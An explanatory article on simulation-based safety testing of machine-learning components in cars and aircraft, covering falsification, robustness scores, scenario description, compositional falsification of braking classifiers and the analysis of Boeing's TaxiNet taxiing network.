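# Simulation-based safety assessment of machine-learning components in vehicles, aircraft and power grids

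## What simulation-based safety assessment is and why it is needed

Simulation-based safety assessment means searching a computer model of a system and its surroundings for dangerous failures, before and alongside trials of the real system. Engineers use it mostly for cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft and power grids, in which software senses and controls a physical process. Many of these systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error instead of hand-written code.

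Most learned components handle either perception or control. Perception components identify what is there. For example, a neural network might take in a camera image and output "pedestrian, 18 metres ahead". Control components determine what to do about it, such as how hard to brake or which power line to switch off. Engineers can check perception outputs against the truth frame by frame, but control decisions have no correct answer to compare against, so engineers can judge them only by what happens afterwards, sometimes many seconds later.

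A component can score well on its own tests while the system that uses it is still unsafe. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) follow information from the sensors through perception and planning to physical action, and point out that it can lose or change its meaning at every boundary between these stages. They are writing about very large general-purpose networks, but the same applies to a small pedestrian detector. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of fifty, the effect depends on which frame it misses and what the braking software does in the meantime.

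Mathematical proof would be the cleanest alternative to testing, but it works only for some systems. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls methods that use a system's internals white-box, and methods that only feed in inputs and observe outputs black-box. With white-box methods, analysts can prove properties of small neural networks from their weights, the numbers set during training. Networks with millions of weights are generally too large for this, so analysts have to run the system and observe what it does.

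### Why real-world testing is not enough

Some of the most important tests would hurt people. Testers cannot send a child out between parked cars to see whether a vehicle brakes, and grid operators will not black out a city to test a new controller. Test tracks with dummies help, but a team has time to set up only a few scenarios.

The other obstacle is rarity, and here the arithmetic is worth following. Suppose a car has a fatal failure with probability $F$ in any given mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. After $n$ clean miles, the 95% upper bound on $F$ is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

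$$(1-F)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to human drivers' death rate in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how much driving would be needed for more common harms and more ambitious claims. The years in the table are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

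| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than this, given no failures at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate is 20% better than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

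The 275 million figure is the lowest in the deaths column, but most cars with half the human death rate would still fail that test. Such a car would average about 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it would have only about a 22% chance of finishing with none.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, accepts RAND's arithmetic but replaces the fleet of 100 with 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year. They would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and the 275 million in about five months. That is a fair correction, but 100,000 cars in daily use are already on public roads, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before release. The software also changes over those months, so miles driven on an old version are weaker evidence about the new one. The exposure argument is therefore strong for deaths before release but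 much weaker for ordinary crashes, since a few million miles already provide evidence about those.

### The parts of an assessment

If most miles are uneventful, it makes sense to test the eventful ones. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed deliberately varying the situations and documenting where each came from, instead of counting distance. An assessment built that way has six parts.

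- The system under test is the complete set of software, and sometimes hardware, whose safety is in question. For automatic braking that means the detector, the decision logic and the brake controller together.
- The simulator computes how the physical world responds and what the sensors would register. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan (2019) separate a model of the plant (the physical machine) from a model of outside influences such as turbulence or a driver's behaviour.
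- The scenario model describes the surroundings and how others behave over time. It leaves some values open, often with a probability for each.
- The requirement is a precise statement of what must hold throughout a run, for example that the distance to any obstacle stays above zero.
- The search method picks the next test to run. Random choice is the simplest method. Others use the results so far to steer towards trouble.
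- The verdict covers a single run (requirement met or broken, and by how much) and then the whole set of runs.

The phrase virtual test environment covers the entire set-up: models, software, data and the process of using them.

Corso and colleagues write the whole setup as one function, $s = f(x)$, where $x$ is a sequence of disturbances, such as a gust, a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of pace, and $s$ is the resulting sequence of states. With five possible disturbances at each of twenty moments, there are $5^{20}$ possible sequences, or about 95 trillion, and twenty moments is a short run. Trying them all is impractical, so the choice of search method matters.

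Tests also differ in whether the system's actions affect what it senses next. In an open-loop test the inputs are fixed in advance, as when an engineer plays a recorded drive to a pedestrian detector and counts the misses. In a closed-loop test the inputs depend on the system's earlier actions. If the car brakes late, for example, the pedestrian fills more of the following image, which may make her easier to detect, or may cut off her head and feet and make her harder to detect. Open-loop tests are cheap and can use real recordings, but they cannot show whether a run of misses would end in a collision, because the detector has no effect on how the recorded car was driven.

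### From a sentence to a concrete test

Scenarios start as discussions between experts and end up as input files. Menzel and colleagues found that the early phases of ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, need descriptions in natural language, while its test phases need exact, machine-readable values. They proposed three levels of scenario description so that no single format has to meet both needs.

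*SceML* (2021) gives an example in which a car turns right at an intersection and a bicycle crosses the street. The functional scenario describes this in words. The logical scenario replaces the words with variables and ranges: a lane width of 2.5 to 3.5 metres, a car speed of 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second and a bicycle speed of 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second. The concrete scenario has one number for each variable, such as 3.0, 1.3 and 1.0, and a simulator can run it.

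The ranges come from the operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, load levels) for which the makers designed the system. Testing an automated driving system for motorways requires ranges for rain and curve radius. Menzel and colleagues observe that tests of a system for parking garages need the building's layout but may be able to ignore the weather.

With only three variables, the bicycle example has 605 combinations in steps of 0.1 and 418,241 in steps of 0.01. An evenly spaced grid can also miss dangerous combinations that lie between its points. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work by Mori and colleagues in which grid sampling missed scenarios more critical than the ones it simulated.

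Practitioners have since added a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between the functional and logical levels. An abstract scenario specifies constraints but not how the road users satisfy them. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an overtaking manoeuvre in which one car begins 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, moves to the lane on its left, and ends 5 to 10 metres ahead in the original lane. Their software looks for vehicle paths that fit this description, and a monitor checks each simulated run against it.

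The term "concrete scenario" causes confusion because it is ambiguous. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) note in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* that the original definition could mean either the starting conditions of a test or the full sequence of events in it. The two meanings are equivalent for a recorded drive but not for a closed-loop test, where the system under test affects what happens after the start. The same starting conditions can lead to a near miss with one software version and a collision with the next.

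### How much of the system is real

Simulation does not have to mean that everything is simulated. Engineers speak of putting some real part "in the loop" with a simulated rest.

In a software-in-the-loop test, the driving or control software runs on ordinary computers, and the vehicle, sensors and surroundings are all models. These tests can run faster than real time, with thousands in parallel. A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the actual electronic control unit, or another physical part, to a simulator that feeds it signals. This can reveal timing faults, overloaded processors and unexpected electrical behaviour, but the simulator has to run in real time. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on a track or a test bench while software inserts simulated traffic into its sensor data. This tests the real tyres and brakes without the risk of hitting a real pedestrian.

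Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and Smallbone, researchers from Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology, note that automated search can also run on actual hardware, although they simulated theirs. The more real equipment a test uses, the fewer runs are practical.

Large systems often come from several suppliers who will not share their source code. Co-simulation lets each supplier provide a sealed model instead, and the models exchange inputs and outputs at set times. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a ship's collision-avoidance system this way. With sealed models, the search method may have access to only part of what happens inside the system.

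Every modelled part introduces some simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between what a system does in simulation and what it does in the same situation in the real world. The size of this gap has to be measured, and it differs between, for example, a model of tyre friction and a model of how wet asphalt looks to a camera.

### Giving a run a score

A pass or fail result gives a search method little information. If 10,000 runs all pass, they look equally good, even though the car may have stopped about 10 cm from a cyclist in one of them. The usual remedy is a robustness value, which measures how far a run is from violating a requirement (positive) or how badly it violates it (negative).

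Take the requirement "always at least 5 metres from any obstacle". Subtract 5 from the distance $d_t$ at every moment, and keep the smallest result:

$$\rho = \min_t \,(d_t - 5).$$

Suppose a run gives distances of 12, 7, 4 and 6 metres. The margins are 7, 2, −1 and 1, so the robustness value is −1. The car broke the requirement by one metre at the third reading. We take the minimum for a requirement that must always hold because a single violation breaks it. For a requirement that something happen eventually, such as reaching a destination, we take the maximum.

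Falsification is the search for an input that makes the system break a requirement, and a run that breaks it is a counterexample. With robustness values, falsification becomes a search for the lowest value. A run that scores 0.3 is a better starting point than one that scores 7, so the method tries small changes to its input and keeps the ones that lower the score.

The score doesn't distinguish a brief intrusion from a lasting one, since four readings of 4 metres also score −1. Corso and colleagues warn that combining quantities on different scales causes problems too. In one of their examples, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Enough separation in either direction satisfies this requirement, so the score at any instant is the larger of the two margins. For aircraft 3,000 feet apart horizontally, it is 2,500 whether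 they are 90 feet apart in height or level. Until the horizontal gap closes, the score doesn't reflect such changes in height, so it can't guide the search towards the dangerous ones. Rescaling the quantities helps if the engineers know their ranges beforehand.

### Three questions, and what a clean result is worth

Corso and colleagues sort assessments by whether they check if any failure exists, find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. The last two need a model $p(x)$ of how often each disturbance occurs in real life, drawn from data or expert judgement.

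In a made-up example, a braking system fails under exactly three disturbance sequences, with probabilities of 1, 4 and 0.5 in a million per encounter. Falsification is finished when it finds any one of them, which may be the rarest. Most-likely-failure analysis should return the one with probability 4 in a million. Probability estimation should return the sum, 5.5 in a million. Plain random simulation would need about 180,000 runs on average to find even one failure, and many more for a steady estimate. Engineers therefore use importance sampling, which makes failures common in simulation and corrects the count afterwards.

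*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the failure probability directly, because a method that maps out all the failures will also find individual failures and the most likely one. Falsification tends to settle on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Estimating the probability directly makes sense when $p(x)$ is accurate. Early in development it often isn't, and one counterexample that an engineer can replay and fix is then more useful than a failure rate computed from guessed frequencies.

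A search that finds no failures raises confidence but proves nothing about the runs that nobody tried. The 3/n rule applies to simulated runs as it does to miles, so 3,000 clean runs support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would fail. But this holds only if the runs were drawn at random with real-life frequencies. Corso and colleagues also give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 1.8 million clean runs to support the same claim. A search designed to find failures does not draw runs at random, so neither formula applies when it finds none. Engineers can then use measures of coverage, such as the size of the largest region of the disturbance space that contains no test.

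Even perfect coverage would leave two problems. The requirement may omit something that matters. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space meets "always at least 5 metres away", even though it never takes anyone anywhere. The simulator may also be wrong in exactly the conditions where the real system fails. For these reasons, simulations that find no failures usually serve as one piece of evidence in an assurance case (also called a safety case), a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation among other methods, but expected some uncertainty to remain whatever developers did before release.

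### The kinds of failure that engineers look for

"Failure" has a narrower meaning in engineering than in everyday speech. Sitorus and colleagues take their definitions from reliability analysis. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true one. A failure is the event in which an item stops performing a required function, and a fault is the item's state afterwards. An error need not lead to a failure. If a detector places a pedestrian half a metre too far to the left, the car may still stop in time.

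The failure scenarios that assessments target fall into five groups, according to where the trouble starts:

- Unusual surroundings: low sun, a load that has fallen off a lorry, a surge in electricity demand that the training data never contained.
- Perception errors: the object is ordinary and the component misses it, mislabels it or puts it in the wrong place.
- Unsafe control decisions: the system has a correct picture of the situation and still acts badly, for example by braking too late.
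- Component faults: a sensor goes dead, a message arrives late, a memory cell flips. Engineers study these through fault injection, inserting errors into a running system on purpose to see whether harm follows.
- Interactions in which each part behaves plausibly and the combination is dangerous.

The groups overlap. Fog makes the surroundings unusual and causes perception errors, and a late message can make a sound control decision unsafe. The grouping is useful mainly because each group calls for a search over something different: weather and objects, detector outputs, traffic situations, and hardware states.

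Interactions between components are the hardest to foresee. Sitorus and colleagues say that checking a ship's components one by one is weak evidence about the whole ship because the components interact. In a braking example with invented numbers, a car travels at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour, towards a pedestrian 25 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 14 metres to stop once the brakes engage. The specification allows the camera software up to 0.5 seconds to respond, the planner 0.2 and the brakes 0.2. If each takes half its allowance, the car travels 6.3 metres before slowing and stops 4.7 metres short of the pedestrian. If any one of them takes its full allowance and the others take half, the car still stops in time. If all three take their full allowance, the car travels 12.6 metres before slowing, needs 26.6 metres in total to stop, and hits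 the pedestrian, even though each component would pass a separate test.

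## Automatic emergency braking and the classifier errors that cause a crash

Automatic emergency braking systems slow a car when a collision is likely and the driver has not reacted. Many rely partly on a camera and an image classifier, a neural network that labels each picture, for example as "car" or "no car". All image classifiers make mistakes, and engineers need to know which mistakes would cause a crash.

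*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) presents a way to find classifier errors that cause a crash. One difficulty is the number of possible images. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million values, each between 0 and 255, so there are $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible pictures, a number with about 4.3 million digits. Most are noise that no camera would record, but there are still far too many realistic ones to test.

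The other difficulty is that many misclassifications are harmless, for example because a radar has already detected the car. Researchers had good methods for finding images that fool a network, but they tested the network alone, so they could not separate the dangerous errors from the harmless ones.

### Narrowing the search

Compositional falsification splits the search between the car and the classifier. It uses two imaginary classifiers, one that is always right and one that is always wrong, and has five steps:

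1. Simulate the car with the perfect classifier from many starting speeds and distances, and record which starts are safe.
2. Do the same with the classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starts that were safe in step 1 and unsafe in step 2. These form the region of uncertainty.
4. Generate images that match this region, run the real classifier on them, and collect the ones it gets wrong.
5. Simulate the whole system, with the real classifier, on those images. Any crash is a counterexample.

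If no run ends in a crash, the analysts revise the region and repeat steps 4 and 5 until they find a counterexample or run out of time. In symbols, the region of uncertainty is

$$U_{rou} = U^{+}_{\varphi} \setminus U^{-}_{\varphi},$$

where $\varphi$ is the requirement, $U^{+}_{\varphi}$ is the set of starts that meet it with the perfect classifier, and $U^{-}_{\varphi}$ is the set that meet it with the always-wrong one.

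Outside this region the classifier's answers should make no difference, because the car either crashes even with perfect perception or stays safe even when the classifier never detects anything. The second case relies on the assumption that a classifier can do no worse than be wrong all the time. This is plausible for braking, but a controller that changes mode whenever a detection drops out might behave worse with an intermittent classifier than with one that never detects anything.

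Keeping the computationally demanding parts separate reduces the total computation. Steps 1 and 2 involve only a speed and a distance, while step 4 involves images but no vehicle simulation. Only step 5 needs everything together, and few candidates remain by then.

### Describing an image with three numbers

Step 4 still requires a manageable set of images. Dreossi and colleagues started from a picture of a two-lane desert highway, placed one car on it, and varied the car's lateral position, its distance from the camera, and the brightness of the picture. They scaled each variable to run from 0 to 1, so the image space is a cube in which every point corresponds to a picture that a program can generate. At (0, 0, 0) the car is on the left, close and in a dark picture, and at (1, 1, 1) it is on the right, far away and in a bright one.

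Distance connects this cube to the braking model because it appears in both. The researchers set the conversion by hand. A starting distance of 40 metres corresponds to 0.2 in the cube and 56 metres to 0.28, which implies that 1 corresponds to 200 metres.

The researchers then had to choose which points to test. Random points tend to clump and leave gaps. An evenly spaced grid has no gaps larger than its spacing, but the analyst has to choose that spacing before knowing how fine it needs to be. Low-discrepancy sampling avoids both problems. The discrepancy of a set of points is the largest difference, over all boxes inside the cube, between a box's share of the points and its share of the volume. A low-discrepancy sequence keeps this difference small however many points the analyst has drawn, so sampling can stop at any time.

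The Halton sequence is one example. To get the $i$-th point in one dimension, write $i$ in a prime base, reverse the digits and put "0." in front. In base 2, the numbers 1 to 5 are 1, 10, 11, 100 and 101. They become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11, 0.001 and 0.101, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8. Each new point falls in a gap that the earlier ones left. For three dimensions, the analyst uses a different prime base for each dimension.

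Dreossi and colleagues used a related method, lattice sampling, to pick 1,000 points, and ran AlexNet and Inception-v3 on the resulting pictures. Both networks were well-known classifiers at the time, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers interpolated between the 1,000 results to make a rough map of where each network fails. On 300 new random points, the map's predictions differed from AlexNet's results 8.7% of the time and from Inception-v3's 17.3% of the time, so the map is accurate enough to suggest where to look for failures but not to replace the network.

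According to the map, AlexNet usually detected a car in either lane but often missed one in the middle of the road. Inception-v3 made fewer errors, one of which was a miss surrounded by pictures that the network classified correctly.

### Which errors ended in a crash

The first case study used a car modelled in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems. Its radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on the camera, and a detection puts it into a warning mode in which the driver should brake. If the driver does not, the system brakes by itself, and it brakes fully once a crash is unavoidable. The obstacle was a stationary car up to 60 metres ahead, and the starting speed was up to 40 mph. The distance to the obstacle had to stay above zero at all times. Since the classifier has no influence within 30 metres, the region of uncertainty lies entirely beyond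 that range.

One starting condition in the region is a speed of 25 mph at a distance of 40 metres, which sets the image's distance coordinate to 0.2. The map suggested that AlexNet would miss a car at that distance if the lateral position was between 0.4 and 0.5 and the brightness was 0.2. The researchers generated the image with lateral position 0.5 and simulated the full system. The robustness value was −24.60, and a negative value means that the run broke the requirement. Taken literally, the value puts the car 24.6 metres past an obstacle it would already have hit, so only the sign is informative.

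| Starting speed | Starting distance | AlexNet's result | Robustness value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | missed the car | −24.60 | crash |
| 27 mph | 45 m | missed the car | −23.86 | crash |
| 27 mph | 45 m | detected the car (moved to the right) | 9.09 | safe |
| 31 mph | 56 m | missed the car | −24.38 | crash |
| 31 mph | 56 m | detected the car (moved to the left) | 12.41 | safe |
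| 28 mph | 50 m | missed the car | 9.93 | safe |
| 24 mph | 35 m | missed the car | 7.40 | safe |
| 25 mph | 45 m | missed the car | 7.67 | safe |

The two pairs at 27 and 31 mph are the best evidence that the classifier was responsible. Within each pair, speed, distance and brightness are the same, and only the obstacle's lateral position in the picture differs. Moving the obstacle to where AlexNet could detect it turned a crash into a safe stop.

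The last three rows are misses that did no harm, and they follow no obvious rule, which is why step 5 is necessary. For example, the run at 24 mph and 35 metres was safe and the run at 25 mph and 40 metres was not, even though the car would reach the obstacle sooner in the first run (3.3 seconds) than in the second (3.6 seconds).

AlexNet may not have been the only problem. A car at 25 mph can stop within 30 metres by braking gently, at about 2.1 metres per second squared, so the radar should have left enough room even after a miss by the camera. These crashes may therefore be due as much to how the simulated controller takes over from the camera as to the network, and an engineer could try to fix either.

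By contrast, correcting the isolated error by Inception-v3 would not have prevented any crashes. The error occurred with the obstacle 4.88 metres away, where the system uses the radar and ignores the classifier. From that distance, the simulated car hit the obstacle at any starting speed of 4 mph or more, even with a perfect classifier.

### A braking system with only a camera

The second study used a driving simulator from Udacity, an online education company. The car steered itself along fixed waypoints and braked when a small network detected a cow in the camera image. The researchers trained the network on 800 road images and tested it on another 200, of which it classified 95% correctly.

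This time the three parameters were the cow's sideways displacement (up to 4 metres either way), its rotation, and the intensity of red in the image. Sampling found a cluster of misclassified images and one isolated error. The researchers simulated the misclassified images without first using the two imaginary classifiers, and in most of those runs the car hit the cow.

They give no count, but the contrast with the first study makes sense because this car had no radar. Nothing else could trigger the brakes when the network missed the cow, and the 95% accuracy figure does not measure that dependence on the network.

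### What a designer learns, and what stays unknown

AlexNet's errors suggest that the training data has too few pictures of cars in the middle of the road. The region of uncertainty shows where the system depends on the camera alone. A radar with a longer range would shrink that region, and a designer could measure by how much before buying one.

In 2017 the procedure identified classifier errors but did not correct them. Dreossi and colleagues left it to future work to determine which scenarios to add to a training set, and both studies took place entirely in simulation. The two large networks are also old. AlexNet dates from 2012 and Inception-v3 from 2015, so their particular errors are weak evidence of how the classifier in a current car would fail. The procedure does not depend on these networks, since it only needs a classifier that it can run on chosen images.

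The method cannot find failures outside the parameters the analyst chose. The desert-road study varied position, distance and brightness, so it could not have revealed a problem with fog, a motorcycle or a car of an unusual colour. The method also cannot prove safety. The researchers say a proof would need a verifier for the two simplified systems and a systematic way to cover the whole region of uncertainty.

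Later work has combined proof with testing. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) examined a simplified braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. They assume that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough and the laser's when there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the radar and laser readings are close to the true distance. The median equals one of these readings or lies between them, so it is also accurate, even if the camera is wrong. Vin and colleagues proved this formally and used their simulations to test the remaining conditions.

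To illustrate the gain with invented numbers, suppose that the guarantees cover 60% of situations and that 1,000 simulations of the other 40% all pass. Those runs are equivalent to 2,500 situations drawn at random. By the 3/n rule, they support the claim that the distance is wrong in fewer than 0.12% of situations, compared with 0.3% from 1,000 runs without the proof. The claim depends on the manufacturers' guarantees being correct, and it applies only to the simulated system.

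### How the search has developed

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit that implements the Berkeley group's approach. Users describe the surroundings in Scenic, a language for writing random scenes, and choose how to search them. The toolkit offers passive samplers, such as Halton, and active ones, which use the results of earlier runs.

In one example, a car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when that distance fell below 15 metres. The search varied the positions of all the objects, the car's speed and reaction time, and the colour of the broken-down vehicle. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. The search could find this failure only because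 its parameters included the vehicle's colour.

Active samplers can get stuck on one kind of failure. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VERIFAI*, addressed this by dividing each parameter's range into buckets and giving every bucket a score:

$$Q_j = \hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_j}}.$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_j$ is the share of tests in bucket $j$ that produced a counterexample, $T_j$ is the number of tests in that bucket, and $t$ is the number of tests so far. The sampler picks the bucket with the highest score. After 100 tests, a bucket with 50 tests and a 40% failure rate scores 0.83, while a bucket with 5 tests and no failures scores 1.36, so the sampler picks the second bucket next. In seven traffic scenarios, this sampler found slightly fewer but more varied counterexamples than VerifAI's existing active sampler. Running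 five simulations in parallel increased the number of tests in half an hour by a factor of 2.7 to 5.

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests planning, the part of the software that decides where the car should go, instead of perception. It uses the planner from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Most of this planner is structured program code rather than a trained network, so the researchers could read it and extract the transitions it allows between driving situations, such as from following a lane to stopping at a stop sign. They combined 30 of these transitions with 32 behaviours of one other vehicle. A genetic algorithm then guided the search by keeping the most promising tests and mutating them.

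Of 20,635 tests, 520 ended in a collision, a car that would not move or a failed manoeuvre. Kim and colleagues traced these to 15 root causes. In one, the planner rejected a lane change because the lane centres were 3.88 metres apart and its limit was 3.8 metres. They patched four of the causes, and those problems disappeared without apparent side effects. In a nine-hour comparison, random testing found 4 distinct bugs and the full method found about 10.

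One of the unpatched bugs is an emergency-braking failure that a better classifier would not prevent. Apollo reliably detected a stopped vehicle from about 20 metres and needed only about 6.5 metres to stop at full braking. But the software that smooths the planned path for comfort ruled out full braking, and the car crashed. The search covered a limited range of traffic, since every test had only one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction. The tests also exercised only 63% of the decision outcomes in the parts of the planner that the researchers measured.

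Simulation time limits all of these searches, and some recent work tries to predict which tests are worth running. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles Safety Testing*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) studied 6,122 simulated tests of a lane-keeping system, half of which ended with the car leaving its lane. They used instance space analysis, which selects the features that best separate failed tests from passed ones and plots every test on a two-dimensional map. The failures clustered on roads where a long straight led into a sharp bend.

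Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the outcome of a simulation. The best reached an F1 score of 0.936, where 1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms. But half of its inputs, such as how much the car steered, are known only after the simulation has run, so it can't be used to decide whether to skip a run. A classifier that used only road shape scored 0.889 and missed 13% of the failures. It would also raise more false alarms in practice, because only about one road in ten caused a failure in the full dataset. At that rate, roughly half of the roads it flagged would be safe.

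*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) predicts something easier, whether a fast, simple simulator and a slow, realistic one would give the same result. If they probably would, the test runs in the fast simulator, and otherwise in the slow one. In one of the paper's three scenarios, emergency braking for a pedestrian, the fast simulator gives the driving software the true positions of obstacles, much like the perfect classifier of 2017. In the slow one, the software has to work them out from simulated laser measurements. When a test passes in the fast simulator and fails in the slow one, the cause may again be a perception error, although the two simulators also model the car's motion differently.

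Across the three scenarios, Sorokin and colleagues found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the slow simulator, counting only failures that the slow simulator confirmed. They also ran 31% fewer slow simulations. Choosing between the simulators at random did not produce the same gains, which suggests that the predictions caused them.

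## Boeing's taxiing aircraft and the redesign of its neural network

TaxiNet is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a forward-facing camera on the right wing. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. From each picture, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft and the centreline (the heading error). A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.

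The 2017 braking study found dangerous classifier errors but did not correct them. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the same group's VerifAI toolkit to find TaxiNet's failures in simulation, work out their causes and train a better network. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without saying which images it had used for training, so they could not guess the failures from gaps in the data. Boeing later identified the images, and the researchers trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The results were qualitatively the same, and the figures below come from this second round.

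### The controller and the requirement

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the steering rule for the version of TaxiNet that they studied:

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta,$$

where $p$ is the estimated cross-track error in metres, $\theta$ is the estimated heading error and $\phi$ is the steering angle in degrees. If the aircraft is 2 metres off the centreline and pointing straight down the runway, the controller steers about 1.5 degrees back towards the line. If the aircraft is on the line and the network wrongly reports an offset of 2 metres, the controller steers it off the line by the same angle.

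Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues also wanted to test starts up to 8 metres away, which would break this requirement immediately, so they relaxed it for those tests. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. That is the same as being within 1.5 metres at every moment from second 10 to second 30, so the robustness value is

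$$\rho = \min_{10 \le t \le 30} \,(1.5 - |p_t|),$$

with $p_t$ now the true offset. An aircraft that starts 5 metres away and is never more than 1.4 metres off after second 10 scores 0.1. If it reaches the line in time but later drifts 4 metres away, it scores −2.5.

### Writing the runway scenes as a program

The tests ran in X-Plane, a flight simulator, which rendered the camera images and computed how the aircraft moved. The tests were closed-loop, so a bad steering command changed the next image. Six values defined each test: the aircraft's sideways position, its distance along the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The researchers had also varied a tyre mark on the runway, but they dropped it after finding that it made almost no difference.

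They described the possible scenes in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language in which a variable can hold a range or a list of options with probabilities, instead of a single value. For example, `Plane at (-8, 8) @ (0, 2000)` places the aircraft at random up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and up to 2,000 metres down the runway. Each run draws one value for each variable and produces one concrete scene. If the scene breaks a constraint the user has written, Scenic discards it and draws again.

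Values can depend on each other, which matters for weather because some clouds never bring rain. Two thirds of the TaxiNet scenes had no rain, and all six cloud types were equally likely in them. For the other third, the program chose a random rain level between 25% and 100% and used only rain clouds. X-Plane did not seem to render any rain below about 25%, so the tests contained no light rain. The time of day was between 6 am and 6 pm, and the aircraft's heading was up to 30 degrees off the centreline.

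A Scenic program originally defined one fixed distribution. For this study, Fremont and colleagues added parameters whose values are set by an outside search method. A user can, for example, have the colours of two cars chosen at random and let an optimiser choose the distance between them.

### From 4,000 runs to the causes of failure

Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 random scenes. TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement in 55.2% of them and left the runway in 9.1%. These percentages depend on which scenes the program generates. In many of them, the aircraft started well away from the centreline and at a sharp angle, so the failure rate in ordinary taxiing could be quite different.

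To find the causes, the researchers plotted the robustness value against each parameter. With only six parameters, they could analyze the plots by eye, without VerifAI's clustering tools.

TaxiNet's performance varied most clearly with distance along the runway. It was about equally good along most of the runway, but between 1,350 and 1,500 metres the typical robustness value fell to about −30, which puts the aircraft more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map showed that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated pictures the crossing hid both the centreline and the edge markings. Only 7.5% of the tests started in this stretch, so the crossing could account for most of the runs that left the runway, but only for a small part of the 44.8% that missed the requirement.

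Time of day affected more of the tests. TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which the researchers attributed to dim light. At 8 am the aircraft did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm the reverse was true.

TaxiNet did poorly on clear afternoons but very well at noon, when the light was brightest, so brightness could not explain the poor results. Comparing the images, the researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow came into view shortly after noon and moved across the frame during the afternoon, and that clouds made it much fainter. To test whether the shadow was responsible, they wrote a new Scenic program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, varying only the time of day, and ran it in X-Plane with and without shadows. The afternoon swings in performance disappeared without shadows.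 Because nothing else differed between the two sets of runs, this is strong evidence that the shadow caused the swings, at least in the simulator. This test would be impossible on a real runway, where nobody could remove the shadow without changing the light.

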